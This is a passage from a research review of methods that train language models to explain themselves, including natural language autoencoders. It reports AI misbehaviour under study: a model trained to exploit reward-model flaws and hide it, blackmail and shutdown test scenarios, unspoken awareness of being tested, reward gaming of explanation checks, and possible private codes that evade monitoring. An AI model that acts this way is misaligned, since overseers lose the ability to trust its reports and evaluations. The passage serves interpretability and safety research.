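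The explainer receives a prompt and two responses, one of which the reward model scored higher, and proposes reasons for the difference. One reason might be that the reward model gives higher scores to explanations broken into ordered steps. A language model then adds steps to the lower-scoring response and removes them from the higher-scoring one, while trying to leave everything else unchanged. The reason passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it.

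Testing both directions guards against some side effects of the editing. If rewriting tended to polish any response and raise its score, false reasons would pass the first test but fail the second. However, adding steps usually adds words, so a preference for long responses would still produce the expected result in both directions.

The explainer first learns to imitate reasons written by GPT-4o. He and colleagues then sample several sets of reasons for each pair of responses and test them all. Reasons that pass both tests form a preferred set, and an equal number of the others form a rejected set. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the explainer on these pairs. For each set, DPO computes the ratio of the probability the explainer now gives the text to the probability it gave before this stage. It adjusts the explainer so that this ratio grows for the preferred set relative to the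 rejected one.

This is preference optimization rather than reinforcement learning proper. He and colleagues collect the test results before the DPO stage and train the explainer on that fixed set, whereas GRPO would sample and score new explanations throughout training. DPO here also doesn't account for how much a reason changed the score, and a reason that passed one test counts the same as one that passed neither.

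The table shows the results for an explainer based on Qwen3-4B, on 300 new pairs with three reasons for each.

| Target reward model | Pass both tests, GPT-4o | Pass both, before DPO | Pass both, after DPO | Preference predicted, before / after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% | 73.6% / 91.6% |
| Skywork | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% | 60.8% / 86.2% |
| RM-Mistral | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% | 78.5% / 86.8% |

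The pattern was the same with two other base models. In all nine combinations, DPO raised the share of reasons that passed both tests by 5 to 16 percentage points. He and colleagues used different editing models for the training data and the evaluation, so the explainer hasn't merely adapted to one editing model. Still, more than half of the reasons failed at least one test. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, and the two results were independent, a quarter of the reasons would pass both by chance.

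The last column shows how often the explanation correctly predicts which response the reward model preferred. These figures are much higher, but the explainer knew which response had won, so its explanation can reveal the winner by accurately describing any difference between the responses, even one the reward model ignores. For example, if only the winner contains a joke, "it prefers jokes" identifies the winner. This leakage would explain how an explainer can predict 92 per cent of preferences when only 48 per cent of its reasons survive both edits.

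He and colleagues also used the reasons to improve the reward models. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral, they identified six possible biases, such as a preference for padding and for confident wording. They added these features to worse responses, trained the reward models to still prefer the better ones, and tested them on RewardHackBench, which measures resistance to such tricks. RM-Mistral's score rose from 70.2 to 78.7. However, training on the same amount of general preference data raised it to 76.2, so targeting the discovered biases added only 2.5 of the 8.5 points. It added about 3 of 7.6 points for FsfairX and less than half a point for Skywork.

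### Models that explain themselves

A language model can also explain its own behaviour. *Self-CTRL* tests this first on a problem where the right explanation is a single number. A language model learned to imitate 100 named coins with different biases by writing sequences of heads and tails. For half of the coins, it also learned to state the probability of heads. For the rest, it saw only flips and initially could not report the bias of its own flips.

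Reinforcement learning then trained the model to state the biases of 40 of these coins. The reward was the log-probability of the model's own flips under the bias it stated. If the model writes seven heads and three tails, a stated bias of 0.7 receives −6.1 and a stated bias of 0.5 receives −6.9, so the more accurate report gets the higher reward. On these 40 coins, the fit between stated and actual biases (R²) rose from −0.23, which is worse than stating the average for every coin, to 0.65. It was 0.64 on ten coins left out of the reward training. A model trained directly on the true biases of all the other coins did no better on those ten, at 0.62.

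The same method taught a model to describe which requests it refuses. With the new descriptions, a separate model's predictions of the refusals improved from 36 to 92 per cent. But the method rewards agreement between explanation and behaviour, and training can also produce that agreement by changing the behaviour. When *Self-CTRL* changed the behaviour this way, failures on a test with harmful requests fell from 15.0 to 0.5 per cent. This is useful for safety, but it is a poor way to find out how the original model worked.

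In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) reward a model for naming what changed its answer. In one of their examples, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says that Jordan wants to be helpful. Suppose that inserting "secretly" into the prompt changes the model's answer to say that Jordan wants to take the credit. The insertion is the only difference between the two prompts, so it caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

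Some insertions are single words, and others are hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", which always point to a wrong answer. Cheah and colleagues balanced the data so that half of the insertions changed the answer. A model that always mentions the insertion, or never does, therefore earns an average reward of 0.5. They evaluate models by the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the model mentioned it, which is zero for both strategies. A model that mentions 80 per cent of the insertions that changed the answer and 20 per cent of those that didn't would score 0.6.

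They trained two models with GRPO on two data sets, one about logical inference and one about social situations, and tested them on held-out questions from these sets and on two new sets.

| Insertion | Model | Held-out questions, before / after | New data sets, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Llama3.1-8B | 0.048 / 0.536 | −0.073 / 0.070 |
| Word | Qwen3-8B | 0.210 / 0.404 | 0.069 / 0.093 |
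| Hint | Llama3.1-8B | 0.038 / 0.664 | 0.012 / 0.246 |
| Hint | Qwen3-8B | 0.058 / 0.607 | 0.048 / 0.691 |

Cheah and colleagues describe the transfer to new data sets as consistent, but their figures support this only for hints. For inserted words, both scores on the new sets are close to zero, with a margin of error of about 0.07.

Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was weaker still. The paper's text says that Llama scored 0.178 on hints after training on words, and interprets this as a sign that the model had learned an abstract rule about disclosing influences. But the paper's results table lists 0.178 as the score on words after training on hints, up from 0.048, and shows that training on words left the score on hints at 0.057. Qwen gained almost nothing on held-out questions in either direction.

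A simple shortcut might explain why hints transfer better. The model writes its explanation after seeing its own answer in the prompt. If that answer matches the hint, the hint probably changed it, because the hint is always wrong. A model could therefore score well on any data set by mentioning the hint whenever the two match. No such rule exists for a random adverb. The resulting explanations would still be correct and useful, but the model would have inferred the cause much as an outsider could.

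The program that checks for mentions only looks for forms of the inserted word. In one printed example, inserting "tutorially" into an answer about giving directions changed the model's choice. The trained model's explanation includes a passing remark that the directions needn't be organised in a "tutorially" fashion. It gets the full reward even though it doesn't disclose that the word made any difference. The check can also miss an explanation that acknowledges the word's effect without using the word itself.

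Cheah and colleagues looked for other ways the models might have gamed the reward. The trained models didn't copy more of the prompt when they correctly named a factor, but they did write shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no factor. The program also recorded each insertion's influence only once, on the untrained model. Training changes the weights that produce both answers and explanations, so an insertion that used to change the answer may no longer do so. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from answers drifting towards the old labels, but they did not measure the drift.

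Supervised training can also teach self-explanation if a program can construct good examples. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, hid each word of a text in turn, found the one whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's answer, and trained the model to name it. They count an explanation as faithful if hiding the named word changes the answer. On sentiment classification, the share of faithful explanations from the larger of two models rose from 14.0 to 25.5 per cent. This is close to the limit, since the constructed examples passed the same test in only about 30 per cent of cases, as often no single word decides the answer. The improvement also extended to other styles of explanation, such as rewriting the text so that the answer changes, which suggests that the models learned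 more than a format.

### The right reason and the model's reason

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is right in only about 13 per cent of cases, for example when the group has accepted a false fact or lacks a definition. The model, Qwen3-8B, reasons in writing before it decides. Mendi and Bent trained it with GRPO on two rewards:

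- accuracy: 1 if the decision is correct, otherwise 0
- accuracy with a bonus: 1.3 if the decision is correct and cutting the reasoning short would have changed it, 1 if it is correct but wouldn't have changed, otherwise 0

The bonus was meant to make the model's decisions depend on its reasoning. Neither reward used the reference reasons, five categories of gap that the makers of the data set built into the conversations. Even so, the share of cases in which the model's stated reason matched the reference rose from 37.8% before training to 42.5% with the accuracy reward and 47.4% with the bonus.

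Mendi and Bent warn against reading this as an increase in faithfulness. The reference reason describes the conversation, and a model may correctly state that the group needs a definition but have spoken up because of something else, such as a question mark. Agreement with the reference is therefore closer to accuracy than to faithfulness. The difference between the two rewards may also not be real, since Mendi and Bent found that results varied more between repeated runs with the same reward than between the two rewards.

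They also trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's activations. At the end of the reasoning, the probes agreed more with the stated reason than with the reference, but this agreement was largely absent before the reasoning began. The agreement at the end could be evidence that the stated reason is the model's real one, or the probes may only be detecting the text the model has just written, which the activations also carry by then.

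The bonus did not make the model's decisions depend more on its written reasoning, possibly because of how Mendi and Bent measured dependence. Without written reasoning, this model speaks at almost every opportunity, including in 99 per cent of the cases where it should stay silent. Cutting the reasoning short pushes it towards speaking. When silence is correct, the cut can therefore easily change the decision, and the model earns the bonus whatever its reasoning contained. Even more decisions changed when Mendi and Bent replaced the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length. A better reward would compare real reasoning with filler.

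GRPO itself was another obstacle. In the original set-up, all the sampled decisions earned the same reward for about 15 in 16 prompts, so the model learned nothing from those prompts, even when it was confidently wrong. Mendi and Bent made the samples more varied and reduced that share to about 3 in 16, but the decisions still didn't improve.

Their tests provide some evidence that the written reasoning matters, even before any reinforcement learning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes predicting the decision from activations scored 0.664 before the reasoning and 0.976 after it. The earlier score was hardly better than the 0.631 of a simple classifier that saw only the text of the conversation. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning also brought decisions closer to the original ones than filler did, though the effect was modest but statistically reliable.

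### Causes in the input and causes in the network

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which a person or a language model does the predicting. This makes sense if faithfulness concerns only behaviour, but not if an explanation is supposed to identify what happens inside the network. Suppose two networks give the same output for every input but compute it in different ways. A reader would predict both equally well from the same sentence, so OPeX would give that sentence the same reward for both networks, even if it was right about one network's computation and wrong about the other's.

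The edits in RewardExplainer and the insertions of Cheah and colleagues go beyond prediction because they can show that a feature of the text causes a change in the output. But the two networks would also respond to every edit the same way. These rewards can show that the word "secretly" changed an answer, but not which components reacted to it or what they computed. The bonus in Why2Speak intervenes on the model's written reasoning, which is closer to the computation because the model reads that text before deciding. It still doesn't show how the model uses the text.

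To reward claims about internal causes, a program has to intervene inside the network and compare the result with the explanation. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains explainer models to predict the results of such interventions. In one task, an experimenter replaces part of a target model's activations with values from another input, and the explainer has to state how the output changes. The target model itself, when trained as the explainer, predicted these changes best. Correct answers in this task could distinguish two networks that give the same output for every input, which predictions of ordinary behaviour cannot do.

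## Activations translated into text by rewarding reconstruction

Nobody can look at an activation and write down what it means, so there are no correct descriptions to compare a language model's descriptions with when rewarding it. Some researchers avoid this problem by training models on questions about activations to which they already know the answers, for instance because an instruction in the prompt determines them. But a network may represent something that nobody thought to ask about.

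A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can be trained to describe activations without a set of correct descriptions. One model, the activation verbalizer, turns an activation into text, and a second, the activation reconstructor, predicts the activation from that text alone. The closer the prediction is to the original activation, the higher the verbalizer's reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic trained NLAs for three of the company's language models, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

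### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

The program first runs some text through the target model and records the activation h at one token, in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. It scales h to length 1, so the reconstructor only has to recover the activation's direction.

The verbalizer has the same architecture as the target model. Its prompt contains a placeholder token and instructions to write four or five short descriptions of a vector. The program replaces the list of numbers that would normally represent the placeholder with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes an explanation z one token at a time, without access to the text that produced the activation.

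The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer h came from. For the open model Llama-3.3-70B, Hugging Face's *NLA Models* lists a verbalizer with 71 billion parameters and a reconstructor with 47 billion, both for layer 53. The reconstructor's prompt presents the explanation as a text to summarise, and the program takes the reconstructor's activation at the last token, just before the summary would begin. Because a network about to summarise an explanation is in a different state from one partway through the original text, the program then multiplies this activation by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) describe this step as carrying one region of the activation space into another.

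If AR(z) is the rebuilt activation and h̄ is the mean activation, the training error and the fraction of variance explained are:

- L = the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖² over activations and sampled explanations
- FVE = 1 − L / (the average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The double bars with the exponent stand for squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. If always guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the NLA's average error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

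For a given explanation z, a small change in the reconstructor's weights changes AR(z) slightly, so the program can calculate the gradient of this error and train the reconstructor by ordinary regression, with the text as input and h as the target. The verbalizer's weights affect the error only by making some explanations more likely than others, so the program trains the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with −‖h − AR(z)‖² as the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used GRPO for NLAs of open models.

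### One training step

Suppose a batch includes an activation from a text about a Korean royal court. The verbalizer writes four explanations of the activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds it from each one, with squared errors of 0.20, 0.26, 0.26 and 0.32.

The program trains the reconstructor on the four texts, which all have the same target, by taking one gradient step to reduce its errors across the whole batch. The verbalizer's update uses those errors as scores, making the first text more likely and the last one less likely. Both updates happen at the same time, but no gradient passes from the reconstructor back to the verbalizer, whose update treats the reconstructor as a fixed scorer.

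In practice, the reward is minus the logarithm of the error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added the logarithm because a few activations in Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, were far longer than the rest and produced huge errors. Scaling all activations to length 1 has since removed that problem. Training was slower in informal tests without the logarithm, but the explanations were better written at the same FVE.

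Both models learn, so the FVE can rise either because the verbalizer writes better explanations or because the reconstructor reconstructs activations more accurately from the same explanations. In the example, the errors could fall even if the four texts stayed the same. The FVE scores the two models together, so only a separate test can show whether the texts have improved.

### The warm start

A plain copy of the target model has never received an activation in place of a token, so when used as the verbalizer it writes nonsense and training becomes unstable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with supervised training. They cut texts off at random points, recorded the target model's activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each shortened text. The verbalizer learned to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation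 from the summary. This warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

The prompt for these summaries asks Opus 4.5 to work out what a language model must be "thinking about" where the text ends, and to list the four or five features the model would use to predict the next words. For a text about Korean history that breaks off at "Annals of the Jos", Opus 4.5 wrote that the name of the Joseon dynasty needs completing. The verbalizer therefore learns to write as if it were reporting a model's thoughts before it is trained with the reconstruction reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases. The style of the summaries also persists through the later training, so the introspective tone of an NLA explanation is not evidence that the verbalizer has found a thought.

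The reward doesn't require the text to be readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the explanations degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising, so the reconstructor could evidently use text that people couldn't read. Besides the warm start, the program applies a KL penalty to keep the verbalizer close to its warm-started version. With both safeguards, the NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The FVE rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps raised it by about the same amount.

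For Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Users may not have to repeat this training for every version of a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that NLAs also worked on lightly fine-tuned copies of their target models. Reconstruction was noticeably worse only for the largest model.

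### Chalnev's version

Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues learned of that work while preparing their own. They also credit Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt with proposing a similar design in 2023.

Chalnev used the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, which is probably much smaller than the larger Claude models, and trained only small add-on sets of weights for the verbalizer and the reconstructor. The warm start used about 50,000 examples, some with questions about a model's behaviour and others in which the verbalizer had to predict the tokens around an activation. Chalnev then ran 4,000 steps of GRPO with four descriptions per activation and a KL penalty. The reward was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

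The cosine similarity reached about 0.8, which is less impressive than it looks because, for vectors of length 1, it corresponds to a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of at most 0.6. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 × (1 − cosine similarity), or 0.4 here, while always guessing the mean gives an average squared error of at most 1. The FVE would be lower if the activations resembled each other, because the mean would then be a better guess.

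The descriptions usually had the right topic and structure but the wrong details. For a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, the verbalizer described Sarah giving away marbles. The descriptions were still specific enough to identify most activations. When Chalnev turned 1,000 of them back into activations, the closest of the 1,000 originals was the correct match 95.7 per cent of the time. Chalnev takes this mostly as confirmation that the round trip from activation to text and back works, not that the descriptions are good.

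Chalnev also compared the descriptions with probes, which are small classifiers trained on the activations. A language model read each description and answered the same yes-or-no question as the probe.

| Question | Correct, probe | Correct, from the description |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Which gender is the person? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Is the news about sport? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
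| Is the text in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Does the text match the stated language? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The probes had an advantage because each was trained for a single question, while the verbalizer was not trained for any particular question. This doesn't fully explain the result for language, which was no better than guessing. Chalnev suspected that the verbalizer had been trained only on English, and adding other languages to the training data raised the figure to 78.5 per cent.

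Arithmetic gave a similar result. After expressions with two-digit answers, a probe could always read the answer's first digit from the activation, but none of the 50 descriptions contained the correct answer. An activation may therefore contain information that its explanation doesn't mention.

### Whether the explanations became more informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the explanations with five evaluations in which they could anticipate what an activation should contain. For example, a conversation may imply the user's occupation without stating it. A grader tried to recover this kind of information from the explanation. Scores improved on all five evaluations during training, for all three Claude models.

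Some improvements were small. On a classification task, the score for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83 to 86 per cent during reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the remaining information may be absent from that layer or difficult to put into words, or that the evaluation may be noisy. They also note that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five tasks. The scores can therefore be used to track progress during training, but they don't show that an NLA reveals anything a reader couldn't infer from the text.

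The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the other two throughout training, yet it did best on four of the five evaluations. The comparison is hard to interpret because the target models differ, but it is a reason not to rank NLAs for different models by their FVE.

In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the verbalizer for Opus 4.6 at several stages of training and taught each version to answer questions about activations. All the versions did better than a copy of Opus 4.6 that had only the question-answering training, but the warm-started version sometimes beat those that had gone through reinforcement learning. Models first trained to reproduce the tokens before an activation often did as well and took less compute to train. Reinforcement learning made the explanations more informative, but it isn't clear that it also made the verbalizer better at reading activations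 in general.

### Steering with edited explanations

An experimenter can also use an NLA to change an activation by editing text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it tends to follow with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA explanations mentioned a rabbit. An earlier study found that Haiku 3.5 plans this rhyme in advance.

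To test whether the plan affected the rhyme, they edited one explanation so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, then subtracted the original version's activation from the edited version's. They rescaled the difference and added it to the target model's activation at the line break. The subtraction removes any error that the reconstructor makes equally in both versions.

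With a strong enough change, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a success rate of about half. Some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, using an NLA for the layer where the earlier study had located the plan.

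The experiment is good evidence that the reconstructor can turn words about mice into a change with the expected effect. It is weaker evidence for the verbalizer, because the researchers wrote the words used for steering. Adding a "mouse" direction might also make the model write "mouse" whether or not it had planned a rhyme.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this last possibility and describe an experiment that avoids it. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after a system prompt containing a formula that rewards even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd one. The reward for even numbers appeared in the NLA explanations, so the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" and steered the model with the difference between the reconstructions of the original and edited text. The model gave odd numbers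 more often than when they steered with a random vector, even though the edit didn't contain the word "odd".

They interpret this as evidence that the explanation captures the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld propose a weaker reading, in which adding the vector works like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. The activation would then influence the choice, but it might represent an instruction or a leaning towards a certain output instead of a belief. The behaviour also depends on small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

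### The language-switching case

Explanations can also suggest hypotheses that researchers then check in other ways. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA explanations referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka", suggesting that the word was not the trigger it appeared to be. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

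They then counted references to languages in the explanations for five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. References to the language it would switch to appeared well before the reply, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbalizer was not just mentioning foreign languages at random.

This suggested that the model had learned to look for signs of a user's "real" language from training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched the training data and found such examples. The discovery supports the explanations better than another reading of the activations would, because the faulty data might easily not have existed. Retraining the model without those examples would show whether they were the whole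 cause.

In another case, Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. An attribution graph, which estimates how internal features contribute to an output, provided a similar check. It confirmed the early calculation but showed that the model had also used the tool's result to some extent, with less weight.

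### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Developers use invented scenarios to test whether a model behaves safely. If the model can tell that it is being tested, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. Some models say in their written reasoning that they suspect a test, but a model might recognise one without saying so. In one test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. In one run, it declined and never mentioned a test, but an NLA explanation contained the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

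To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had a language model grade the explanation for each token. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of the 50 explanations referred to a test. Two of the researchers also graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent of them.

Awareness by this measure exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. For comparison, the measure flagged two of 50 ordinary transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports rates of 16 per cent on a test of destructive actions in coding, 26 per cent on the programming benchmark SWE-bench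 Verified, and less than 1 per cent in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

Two out of 50 is a rough baseline, since the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 14 per cent. A rate just above 5 per cent on an evaluation may therefore not differ from the rate in ordinary coding, but 26 per cent clearly does.

The percentages depend heavily on how many tokens are read. If each explanation had the same independent chance of being flagged, a rate of 26 per cent from 50 tokens per transcript would mean that only about 0.6 per cent of the explanations referred to a test, and reading 500 tokens would raise the rate to 95 per cent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the measure is uncalibrated and its any-of-50 rule arbitrary, and they recommend using it only to compare evaluations or conditions. On the blackmail test, the measure detected less awareness than the model expressed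 in its own words, because the remarks about a test took up only a small part of responses thousands of tokens long. Reading every token would help, but the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so a response of 10,000 tokens would need about five million tokens of explanation.

They also tried to change the model's awareness to see whether the measure changed too. In one method, they steered the target model with the difference between its activations on a prompt that says it is being tested and on a similar prompt that doesn't. On all six evaluations, steering towards awareness raised the measure and steering away from it lowered it. This partly tests whether the verbalizer can report what the experimenters have put in, and it doesn't show whether the verbalizer's reports on an unsteered model are right.

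The other method changed only the prompts. A Claude model rewrote the user's messages in eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

The results show that the measure tracks something that differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that this need not be a belief about being tested, since an activation that encodes artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. One explanation counted as aware, "Consistent with swebench task format", fits their objection well, because a model can recognise the format of a coding benchmark without concluding anything about its own situation. The sentence about a scenario "designed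 to manipulate me" is harder to read that way, but the researchers had no independent record of the model's beliefs to check it against.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

The right answer in the auditing experiment was known in advance because other researchers had trained the model, a version of Haiku 3.5, to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's responses during training. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that lists 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws and to conceal this.

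Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate this model. Depending on the run, the agent could talk to the target model, search its training data, inspect latents from a sparse autoencoder, or read NLA explanations. An audit succeeded if the final report established that the model knew about flaws in reward models and exploited them. Finding odd habits, such as the chocolate, wasn't enough. Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that the researchers had adjusted using 22 reports they graded themselves. They had extended an earlier rubric to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which favours NLAs but should equally favour sparse autoencoders.

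Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of runs when they had an NLA and in less than 3 per cent when they did not, even with other interpretability tools. A typical successful agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found NLA explanations of the response that mentioned "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of reward model biases.

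NLAs also improved the success rate when the agent could search all the training data. They made no difference when it could search only the first-stage data, which contained the invented documents. With only these data, the agent often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. Agents with only the first-stage data did better than agents with all the data, because those with all of it mostly looked in the later training stages. An NLA is therefore most useful when nobody has the relevant data or knows where to look. NLAs did not significantly help the agents find more of the odd habits, but they did help them connect the habits to their common cause.

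The NLA's training data did not include the invented documents, so the NLA was not simply repeating them from that training. But its verbalizer began as a copy of the deceptive model, which had learned about the Oxford study. If the activation contained only "chocolate in a recipe", the verbalizer could have added the connection to reward models from its own weights. This hardly matters to an auditor, since the knowledge came from the deceptive model either way, but it does matter if the explanation is supposed to describe what that activation contained.

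The choice of layer mattered too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained this NLA on a layer just before the middle of the network, where an earlier study had found a feature for flaws in reward models. The main evaluations used a layer two-thirds of the way through the network. Text from NLAs trained there often mentioned individual habits but never the reward models behind them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have no earlier study to help choose the layer.

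## Tests of whether reconstruction rewards true explanations

An NLA's verbalizer is rewarded when the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from its text, whether or not the text is true or useful to a person. The two models could develop a private code, in which ordinary-looking phrases carry information that human readers miss. The verbalizer could copy the target model's input text, which would be accurate but useless to anyone who already has it. It could also give enough detail to identify the activation while misdescribing what the activation does.

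### Codes in the wording

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a private code by rewriting explanations and measuring how far the FVE fell. Paraphrasing an explanation, shuffling its bullet points or translating it into French caused only small drops, and the drops did not grow during training. If the explanations had relied on a code tied to particular English words, translating them would have caused a large drop.

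Two other rewrites, one that removed contradictions and one that cut the explanation to two or three sentences, worsened reconstruction more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discount these results because both rewrites delete information. That is reasonable, but two contradictory claims can't both be true, so the first result is a hint that false claims may also help reconstruction.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Another language model reworded 60 explanations without changing their meaning. Rewording typically moved the rebuilt activation by 2.1 per cent of its distance from one rebuilt from a different conversation's explanation, while shuffling all the words moved it by 15.2 per cent. Denamganaï infers that any private convention concerns word order rather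 than word choice. But shuffled words make little sense to a human reader either, so the result doesn't require a private convention.

About 5 per cent of the rewordings were exceptions and moved the rebuilt activation by more than a quarter of that distance. Denamganaï could not tell which ones by reading them.

### False summaries in the warm start

Rewording an explanation can expose a code that depends on its exact words, but not one that depends on what it claims. Suppose the verbalizer described every text about tax law as a recipe for bread. The reconstructor could learn this connection, which would still work after someone paraphrased the description or translated it into French.

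Denamganaï describes a replication on Qwen2.5-7B that is relevant to this possibility. The experimenters trained two NLAs that differed only in the example explanations used for the warm start, which were ordinary for one NLA and deliberately implausible for the other. A language model then judged what share of the claims in each NLA's explanations was plausible.

| Warm start | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | Final FVE |
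|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| Implausible | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The second NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, although it made hardly any plausible claims. Reinforcement learning made its explanations slightly more plausible and the ordinary NLA's explanations much less plausible. In this experiment, the warm start affected the plausibility of the explanations more than the reward did.

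The result does not prove that the reconstructor was decoding falsehoods, because an implausible explanation may still have the right general theme or contain an accurate fragment, which may be enough to rebuild much of the activation. Denamganaï also notes that the work does not settle whether a language model can validly judge plausibility.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to limit the bias from their warm start by having Claude summarise mostly ordinary text rather than chats, so that it would not speculate about an assistant's motives. They did not carefully study how well this worked. In their own NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning, so the sharp decline on Qwen2.5-7B may not apply to larger models.

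### Copying and summarising the input

Explanations from the Claude NLAs sometimes quote whole sentences from the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that such quotation does not dominate. They add that the verbalizer can't copy the whole input, because an explanation has fewer than 500 tokens and the training activations came from longer texts.

A much shorter copy might be enough, however. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on the last 12 tokens of each text instead of an explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. They also trained an NLA whose verbalizer received activations from 12 consecutive tokens, and it reached about 0.8. Its explanations quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. So an explanation can mostly repeat the last few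 words and still have a high FVE. Bazzani and Mossing do not consider this a major problem yet, because the NLA that copied more did about as well as the ordinary one on most of their evaluations. (Mossing works at Anthropic and helped develop the original NLAs.)

Denamganaï also cites work by Anurin, who concluded that publicly released NLAs mostly summarise their input. Explanations written by one model's verbalizer still worked with another model's reconstructor, though the switch made reconstruction worse by the equivalent of about 20 to 60 per cent of the improvement from reinforcement learning. This is further evidence against a private code, since two separately trained pairs would be unlikely to share one. But it also suggests that much of the FVE comes from describing the text, which both models have read, rather than from describing how one of them processes it.

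The best reply to this criticism is the auditing experiment with Haiku 3.5, in which explanations mentioned reward model biases that the conversation did not. A summary of the conversation could not have included those biases, but the verbalizer may have supplied them from its own weights. Denamganaï cites evidence from Li and colleagues that the output of other methods for putting activations into words often reflects the verbalizer's own knowledge instead of the target model's.

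### Themes, details and repeated claims

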